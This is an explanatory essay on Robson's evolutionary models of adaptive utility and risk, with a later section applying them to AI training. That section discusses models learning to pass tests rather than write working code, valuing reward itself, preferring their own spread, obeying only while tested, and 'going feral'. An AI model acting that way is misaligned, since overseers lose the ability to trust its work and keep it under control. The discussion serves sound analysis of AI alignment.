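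Under this rule, utility is also high more often when outcomes are rising. If there is one threshold and outcomes drift upward by α steps per period, the threshold lags far enough behind that its upward moves outnumber its downward moves by α per period. The agent's utility is then high a fraction (1 + α)/2 of the time. With α = 0.2 that is 60 per cent, compared with 40 per cent if outcomes fall at the same rate. Robson and Robalino connect this to a 1993 study by Robert Frank and Robert Hutchens of intercity bus drivers and airline pilots. Wages in both jobs rise with tenure, and the usual explanation, that employers are recouping an investment in training, fits neither job well.

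Robson and colleagues assume that selection would have produced a rule that performs well, without modeling how the rule evolved. They show that a very simple rule performs well.

### Counting the size of mistakes

Selection depends on how much fitness each mistake loses, whereas minimising errors treats every mistake as equally bad. Netzer (2009), in *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk*, finds that utility should rise most steeply where choices are frequent and mistakes lose the most fitness. As the number of thresholds grows, the density of thresholds that maximises fitness is proportional to f^(2/3), where f is the density of outcomes, whereas the density that minimises errors is proportional to f itself. Where outcomes are eight times rarer, thresholds should be only four times sparser, because mistakes there are rare but wide gaps between thresholds make them large.

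A single threshold now belongs at the mean of the distribution, which is 0.83 in the x⁵ example, rather than at the median. The mean is harder to learn because an agent must know how far away outcomes are, whereas it can find the median by counting the outcomes on each side. Robson and colleagues therefore modify their rule so that a threshold moves with a probability equal to the square root of the width of the interval in which the outcome landed. Wide intervals then narrow faster than they otherwise would. With a finite number of thresholds, the modified rule is only approximately optimal, but the approximation becomes very good as the number grows.

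The treadmill also depends on the criterion. Under the error criterion, average utility must return all the way to its old level, because the average percentile rank is always ½. Under the fitness criterion, it may return only part of the way. With many thresholds, average utility in the example would rise from 0.5 to 0.83 and then settle at 0.58. It can also end higher than before after a change that made every outcome worse. Since selection favours fitness, partial adaptation seems the better prediction, although Robson and colleagues point out that the gain from the modified rule is modest and might not justify its extra complexity.

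Under both criteria, multiplying every outcome by the same factor has no lasting effect on average utility. Robson and colleagues consider this a serious problem for proposals to judge countries by their average happiness, because doubling everyone's income would not raise that average in the long run.

### Bounded happiness, habits and neighbours

Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, a draft of a paper published in 2007, derive adaptation differently. In their model, happiness depends on output, which is affected by both the agent's action and chance. Happiness can only range from 0 to 1, and the agent can't distinguish actions whose expected happiness differs by less than some small amount. Natural selection in the model therefore favors a happiness function that makes the best action stand out from slightly worse ones.

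The solution is a happiness function with a single step. It equals 1 for any output that is more likely under the best action than under the worst action the agent confuses with it, and 0 for any other output. As the agent's discrimination improves, the step approaches the best action's average output.

Suppose the best action yields 10 units on average, a slightly worse one yields 9.9, and luck adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. If happiness rose evenly from 0 at no output to 1 at 20 units, the two actions would differ by 0.005 in expected happiness. If happiness instead jumped from 0 to 1 at 9.95 units, they would differ by 0.04, so an agent that can only notice differences above 0.02 could tell them apart. The same jump would be useless to an agent whose actions yielded about 30 units, since it would be happy whatever it did. The jump therefore has to move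 when the agent's prospects change.

*Evolutionary Efficiency and Mean Reversion in Happiness* (Rayo and Becker 2004), an earlier draft, derives habits and comparison with peers from this requirement. The step belongs at the best estimate of what the agent should have produced, given everything known when happiness is felt. If luck persists from one period to the next, the best estimate is last period's output, so the agent is happy only when output rises. If everyone shares the same temporary luck, such as the weather, the estimate is the average output of the agent's peers. When shared luck also persists, the estimate is the agent's last output plus the change in the peer average. If a forager gathered 10 baskets last season and her neighbours' average has since risen by 2, she needs 12 to be happy. If the neighbours then stay at their new level, their success no longer raises her standard,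 so she gets used to it as she does to her own.

On this account, people compare themselves with others because others' results are evidence of what they could have achieved. The comparison should therefore be weaker when other people's luck is unrelated to one's own, which would not follow from a simple desire for status.

A utility function with a single step is unrealistic because it makes a creature always either blissful or miserable. In *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, Robson and Samuelson (2011) replace the single step with several by letting the agent observe a feature of its circumstances that Nature cannot. In their worked example, the height of each step is proportional to the square root of the probability of the corresponding circumstance. In all these models, utility is steeper where outcomes are more common, but the steepness varies with the frequency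 raised to the power 1, 2/3 or 1/2, depending on how the model represents mistakes. The direction of adaptation is therefore much more reliable than the exact curve.

### Utility in the brain

These arguments work only if utility is substantive, since a mere description of choices has no limited precision to allocate. Substantive utility is neural activity that drives choice. Robson and Robalino also consider the stronger claim that utility is hedonic, or felt as pleasure.

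Two experiments on monkeys support substantive utility. In one, Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz (1999) recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, while monkeys saw signals for rewards that came in pairs. Suppose a monkey prefers A to B and B to C. When the pair was B and C, many neurons were more active for B. When the pair was A and B, those neurons responded to A as they had to B, and to B as they had to C. Their activity depended on which of the two available rewards the monkey preferred, as one would expect if utility adapts.

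William Stauffer, Armin Lak and Schultz (2014) offered two monkeys choices between gambles for juice and guaranteed amounts of it. They used the guaranteed amounts that each monkey treated as equivalent to the gambles to construct its utility function. Both functions were S-shaped and correctly predicted choices between other gambles. The researchers then gave the monkeys unexpected juice and recorded neurons that release dopamine. The neurons' firing rates closely followed the utility function.

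This is good evidence that the brain contains a quantity resembling economic utility, but weaker evidence that this quantity drives choice, because the researchers recorded the neurons when juice arrived and did not manipulate them. Studies of brain damage provide a more direct test. Robson describes a 1997 experiment by Antoine Bechara and colleagues in which people chose cards from four decks, two of which lost money on average. Healthy subjects began to avoid the bad decks before they could explain why, and their skin showed a stress response to those decks. Patients with damage to part of the frontal lobes had no such response and kept choosing the bad decks even after they understood the odds.

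The case for hedonic utility is weaker because dopamine, the best-measured signal, is probably not pleasure. Dopamine neurons respond when a reward exceeds expectations, and neuroscientists disagree about whether dopamine mainly serves learning or wanting. Robson and Robalino associate pleasure with opioid receptors instead, and cite a 2017 experiment in which eating released the brain's own opioids. But unpalatable meals also released them, which is a problem if the release measures enjoyment. Robson and Robalino present no evidence matching opioid activity to a utility function, as Stauffer and colleagues did for dopamine. Their explanation of the hedonic treadmill therefore also assumes that substantive utility produces the satisfaction people report.

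### Are people wrong about what will make them happy?

In 1998 the psychologists David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman found that students in Michigan and California reported similar satisfaction with their lives, although the Michigan students expected Californians to be happier. They attributed this mistaken expectation to a "focusing illusion", in which people overestimate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. In their terms, the decision utility that would guide a move to California exceeds the experienced utility of living there. They concluded that people may make bad decisions as a result.

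Robson and Samuelson reply that selection would produce this gap even if the decisions were the best possible. In their model, an agent makes a choice, sees how it turns out, and then makes another. For the first choice, the agent needs a utility function that rewards good prospects over both periods. Once the agent knows the first result, precision is most useful around the outcomes that are still possible, so the step in the utility function moves there, which raises the standard for happiness after a good result and lowers it after a bad one.

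The agent does better if it fails to foresee this adjustment. In one of their examples, with a value filled in for how far early fitness carries over, an investment of x between 0 and 1 reduces fitness by x² in each of two periods and adds 2x in the second. Total fitness is 2x − 2x², which is highest at x = ½. An agent that ignores the coming adjustment invests ½ and gains ½. An agent that foresees it realises that the early loss will lower its later standard, which offsets the loss in utility. It therefore considers only the net gain in the second period, 2x − x², so it invests the maximum of 1 and gains no fitness overall.

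This shows that a gap between expected and actual happiness isn't enough to prove that a decision was bad. But the model's standard is fitness, and a student who moves to California to be happier has still made a mistake by her own standard. Robson and Samuelson accept that people have no duty to maximise fitness, but they also see little reason to treat experienced utility as the right measure of welfare. Their model can't support or undermine that philosophical position.

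Their reply also conflicts with the explanation of rising wages. In that explanation, Robson and Robalino assume that workers correctly foresee how their utility will adapt and choose the income path with the highest average utility, whereas Robson and Samuelson's model requires agents who do not foresee it. Each assumption could hold for different decisions, but neither model specifies when people anticipate their own adaptation.

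## Testing whether the results carry over to trained AI agents

Robson's models describe creatures shaped by natural selection. Training an AI system is also a kind of selection. Over many rounds, it adjusts the system towards behaviour that earns a higher numerical score, called the reward. Whether Robson's conclusions apply to the resulting agents depends on whether training meets his premises.

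In *Selection Theorems*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth (2021), called results of this kind "selection theorems". They describe which kinds of agent a process such as natural selection, machine-learning training or economic competition will favour in a broad class of environments. Such a theorem might concern whether the agent has goals, what form those goals take, or how they relate to what the agent observes. It can describe only the best-performing agents and leave the reader to assume that selection finds them.

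The Kelly criterion is the closest of Wentworth's examples to Robson's result on risk. It concerns a gambler who makes a long series of independent bets and can stake any share of their wealth on each. A gambler who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth achieves the highest long-run growth rate with probability 1. Suppose each bet pays even money and wins 60 per cent of the time. Staking everything maximises expected wealth, but the first loss ruins the gambler. Staking a fifth each time maximises the expected logarithm, and wealth grows by about 2 per cent per bet.

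The logarithm appears because growth factors multiply, as in Robson's growth-rate criterion. Every dollar staked on a bet shares the bet's outcome, so the Kelly gambler faces only aggregate risk. If the gambler could spread the money over a very large number of independent bets at once, the outcomes would average out and staking everything would be best. Robson's result covers both cases. Wentworth's list does not include Robson's result, although it fits the definition.

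### Would training produce a utility function?

Robson's case for a utility function requires circumstances that change faster than selection can follow, and an agent that can observe them as they arise. Language models fit this premise well, because developers usually fix a model's weights before release and users then make requests that never came up in training. Storage is also limited, since a finite model can't hold a separate answer to every possible request. Both conditions favour some general way of ranking options over a table of fixed responses. But neither implies a single ranking, so Vromen's objection that specialised modules might be enough applies to language models as well as animals.

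The converse of the bandit result carries over less well, because it requires an agent to choose optimally between every possible pair of gambles, and training includes only some of them. Suppose the earlier agent, whose rate of producing offspring is the square root of its food, is trained only on choices where the option with more food on average also has the higher average square root. An agent that scored food by quantity would make no mistakes in these choices, so training would not correct it. It would err only when offered a choice such as a sure 4 units against an even chance of 0 or 9.

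The premise most likely to fail is that the agent doesn't know what Nature knows. In the Rayo–Robson theorem, an agent with that knowledge could have fitness itself as its utility. A language model may come close to having it. Its training text can include descriptions of how developers score such models, and on a programming task it may be able to read the tests that determine its reward. Robson's argument therefore doesn't rule out a model that values the reward itself, rather than intermediate goods such as helpful answers. It doesn't predict such a model either, because other goals can lead to the same choices. A model might also acquire tastes before it understands how it is scored, and keep them afterwards.

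Selection on behaviour cannot settle which goal the model has. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 whenever its program passes a set of tests. It might aim to write working programs, to pass tests or to obtain reward. If the tests are good, all three aims lead to the same programs and the same rewards, so the reward favours none of them. Which aim the model learns then depends on other things, such as which is easiest for the network to learn. If a program can pass the tests without working, the reward favours the last two aims over the first, but still doesn't distinguish between them. Wentworth wants selection theorems to address, among other questions, whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like internal structure.

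### How the update rule affects attitudes to risk

Robson's gamble of 1 or 3 offspring at even odds can be restated with rewards in place of offspring. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial, error and reward, usually aims to maximise average reward. If a model takes the gamble with probability p and otherwise receives a sure reward of m, its average reward is 2p + (1 − p)m. This rises with p whenever m is below 2, whether or not different attempts share the same random draw.

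Sharing a draw across attempts affects only the noise in the average reward. In a batch of 64 attempts at the gamble, that average has a standard deviation of 0.125 if each attempt has its own draw, and 1 if a single draw decides them all. If the adjustments are small enough, this noise averages out over many batches.

Some other methods keep a population of agents and copy each one in proportion to its score. If one draw per generation decides the gamble for everyone, the gamblers again have a long-run growth factor of √3, or about 1.73. Suppose they start out equal in number to agents that always score 1.9. After fifty generations, with the gamble paying off in half of them, there is about one gambler for every hundred of the other agents. If each gambler had its own draw, there would be about 13 gamblers for each of the other agents.

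Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training models to reason, produces a third result. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the attempts take the gamble, the other half take a sure 1.9, and one draw decides all the gambles. Each gambling attempt then scores +1 if the gamble pays 3 and −1 if it pays 1. If the two payoffs are equally likely, these scores average zero for any sure reward between 1 and 3, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between the two rewards. If the gamble paid 3 60 per cent of the time, GRPO would train the model to choose it even over a sure 2.9. Shared draws are plausible because attempts at the same task often depend on the same unknown fact.

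The table gives the sure reward that each method treats as equal to the original gamble, assuming large populations and groups.

| Update rule | Separate draws | One shared draw |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise average reward | 2 | 2 |
| Copy in proportion to score | 2 | 1.73 |
| GRPO | 2 | Anything between 1 and 3 |

These are attitudes to risk in reward. An agent that is risk-neutral in reward can still be risk-averse or risk-seeking with money, depending on how money affects its reward, just as an animal's attitude to risk in food depends on ψ. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents Under Resource Constraints* finds that ending an agent's task when its resources run out can make the agent either risk-averse or risk-seeking.

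After release, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes because they share the same weights. If a million copies recommend the same faulty software, the people who rely on them face an aggregate risk. But by Robson's result, selection would favour more cautious models only if such losses reduced the number of copies and later growth started from that lower number. Developers can replace a failed model everywhere at once, and they run as many copies as demand and hardware allow, so the number of copies doesn't compound in the way that Robson's logarithm requires.

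Developers' choice of which models to keep can even favour risk-taking. Suppose half of the candidates score 1 or 3 at even odds, independently of each other, and the other half always score 2.9. A developer who keeps the top quarter keeps only risk-takers, although the risk-taking half as a whole averages just 2.

### Relative rewards and adaptive utility

GRPO resembles adaptive utility because it judges each reward against the others in its group. A reward of 0.6 counts as good if the group averages 0.3 and as bad if it averages 0.9. Rescaling the rewards also has a similar purpose to adjusting the range of Robson's voltmeter, since it keeps the training updates to a useful size. But the adaptation happens in the training algorithm. The model doesn't normally receive the relative score as an input, and it runs without one after training, so it could still have a completely fixed ranking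 of outcomes.

Neural networks have limited precision too, so adaptive utility could still arise inside one. To test for it, researchers could show a model a run of poor outcomes or a run of good ones, and measure whether which run it saw affects how well it distinguishes two fixed outcomes.

Buchanan and Foster (2026) made the closest measurement in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, where they asked twelve models to choose between investments. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two. This effect tended to be largest in models that were also sensitive to the order of the options, so it may have little to do with adaptation. It also depends on the options currently offered, whereas Robson's thresholds respond to past outcomes.

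### Do language models' choices fit a utility function?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for some randomness in the choices. The fitted utilities predicted new choices more accurately in larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the expected utility of its outcomes. When the largest models answered open-ended questions, they chose the option with the highest measured utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

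This is good evidence that large models rank outcomes fairly consistently, but not that Robson's mechanism is the reason. Larger models had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlap in their initial training text. A model could acquire a consistent ranking from human writing without any selection for good choices. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the models' utilities correlated moderately with how far each outcome would spread the AI or others like it. Selection for reproduction is unlikely to explain this correlation, since developers don't normally reward a model for spreading copies of itself.

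Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) point out in *Incoherent Values?* that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, ranging from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and the same 30 alternatives, twenty times each. A coherent chooser should never pick a better version less often than a worse one against the same alternative. On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5 per cent of the seven-version sequences met this standard. Scores didn't rise steadily with model size. GPT-5.4 scored 41.3 per cent, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 54.1 per cent. Letting these two models reason first raised their scores to 58.6 and 74.3 per cent respectively.

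The test is harsh because a single small dip makes a sequence fail, and most sequences broadly rose. But it also passes a model that ignores the differences between versions. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score at 80.1 per cent, barely changed its choices from one version to the next. The inconsistency is still real, because the models picked the better of two versions of the same outcome about 97 per cent of the time when they compared them directly. The evidence suggests that models have a rough ranking of outcomes, but it doesn't support the claim that they have a precise utility function.

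For Robson, utility also has to drive choice. Mazeika and colleagues could predict a model's utilities from activity inside the network, but that activity may not cause the model's choices, just as the dopamine signals recorded in monkeys may not cause theirs. Models' preferences also predict some behaviours better than others. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) cites research in which models' preferences matched their advice on donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

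### Risk attitudes before and after training

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, fitted many kinds of utility function to models' choices between random lotteries. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best-fitting function predicted 69.6 per cent of choices before the model was trained to follow instructions and 93.9 per cent afterwards. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 74.9 and 82.7 per cent. But the best-fitting function predicted only 60.1 per cent of choices by a Llama model trained to reason, so further training doesn't always make a model choose more like a utility maximiser.

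In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) reached a different conclusion about reasoning models. They gave 20 models variations on three pairs of gambles. Among the leading models, the reasoning models' choices correlated at between 0.86 and 1 with those of a perfect maximiser of expected payoff. The conversational models' correlations were below 0.5. Three pairs of gambles are much easier to fit than a large set of random lotteries, which may explain part of the disagreement with Wang and colleagues.

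Training on average reward would favour near-neutrality towards risk, but reinforcement learning does not seem to have caused it. Ge and colleagues examined open models at successive stages of training and found no systematic effect from reinforcement learning or from training on preferred answers. They suggest that the difference arises earlier, when the models learn to imitate worked examples. A model that has learned to calculate expected values may treat a gamble as a mathematics problem.

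In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) tested 54 models and kept the 29 that were competent and consistent enough to score. On lotteries with a $10 prize, the most common behaviour was to maximise expected value. Clear differences between models emerged only with prizes of at least $1,000. Overall, the models were slightly more risk averse than the 547 people in the study. The models' answers to a questionnaire about risk-taking predicted how risky their advice was on personal dilemmas, such as whether to change careers, but their lottery choices did not. Risk neutrality in lotteries with small prizes is therefore weak evidence about how a model will act elsewhere.

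Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models, which had to answer with a single letter without working anything out. All twelve were risk averse, but the estimated strength of their aversion varied almost fourfold. The estimates imply that the least averse model would choose a 12 per cent expected return with a standard deviation of 35 per cent over a 5 per cent expected return with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, while the most averse model would choose the 5 per cent return.

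Developers can also train a risk attitude directly. Buchanan and Foster trained one model to be nearly risk-neutral and, separately, to be more risk-averse, and its choices closely matched the target each time. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training for risk aversion as a safety measure, on the grounds that a misaligned but risk-averse AI would prefer a modest payment for cooperating to a small chance of a successful rebellion. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues trained models to be risk-averse in low-stakes choices and found that the risk aversion partly carried over to much higher stakes.

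Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, instead trained four models to imitate copies of themselves that had been given a written description of a risk-averse character. They wanted an agent that would value a coin toss for $100 or nothing at about $38. In unfamiliar question formats, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose the target action 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for versions trained on example choices. For the two Gemma models, training on example choices worked at least as well, and the character-trained version of the larger one was too cautious in every close decision.

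These experiments show that imitation can set a model's risk attitude, regardless of which attitude the update rule would favour. None of them varied whether training attempts shared the same random draw, so they don't test Robson's distinction between aggregate and idiosyncratic risk.

### Evolution as a guide to AI goals

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection will act on AI systems and make them selfish, because the systems vary, some spread more than others, and successful features get copied. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that developing AI is more like domesticating animals. Developers choose which systems to copy, can foresee some of the results, and may select for obedience. They also redesign systems in large leaps and borrow ideas from competitors, whereas natural selection typically works through gradual inheritance. Boudry and Friederich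 accept that the danger would be grave if AIs "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. The AIs' numbers could then compound, and Robson's growth-rate criterion would apply.

Domestication is the better description of current practice, but that is only partly reassuring. Developers, like breeders, can select only for what they observe, so a model that obeys during testing passes regardless of its goal.

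A different argument treats human evolution as a precedent for AI training. It holds that evolution optimised humans for genetic fitness, yet people use contraception, so an AI trained for some goal may not pursue it either. One objection is that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not the target of selection. Suppose a moth breeder lets the lighter moths reproduce, and the gene variant for light wings leaves 45 copies for every 32.5 left by the variant for dark wings. These numbers measure the light variant's fitness advantage, but the breeder was selecting for lightness. In nature, the favoured trait also changes. Pollution gave dark moths better camouflage, and cleaner air later reversed the advantage.

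On this view, people have largely kept the goals that selection gave them. These include sex, having children and caring for them, as well as other goals that compete with these. People also limited the size of their families long before modern contraception, and foragers had smaller families than farmers. An AI trained on one constant criterion might therefore stay closer to its goal than humans seem to have stayed to theirs.

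The objection is right that selection acts on particular traits, and in Robson's models creatures do come to want food and sex rather than fitness. But the worry about AI remains, because selecting by a constant criterion still can't separate goals that satisfy it equally well. A programming model trained on tests that never change may still learn to pass tests rather than to write programs that work.
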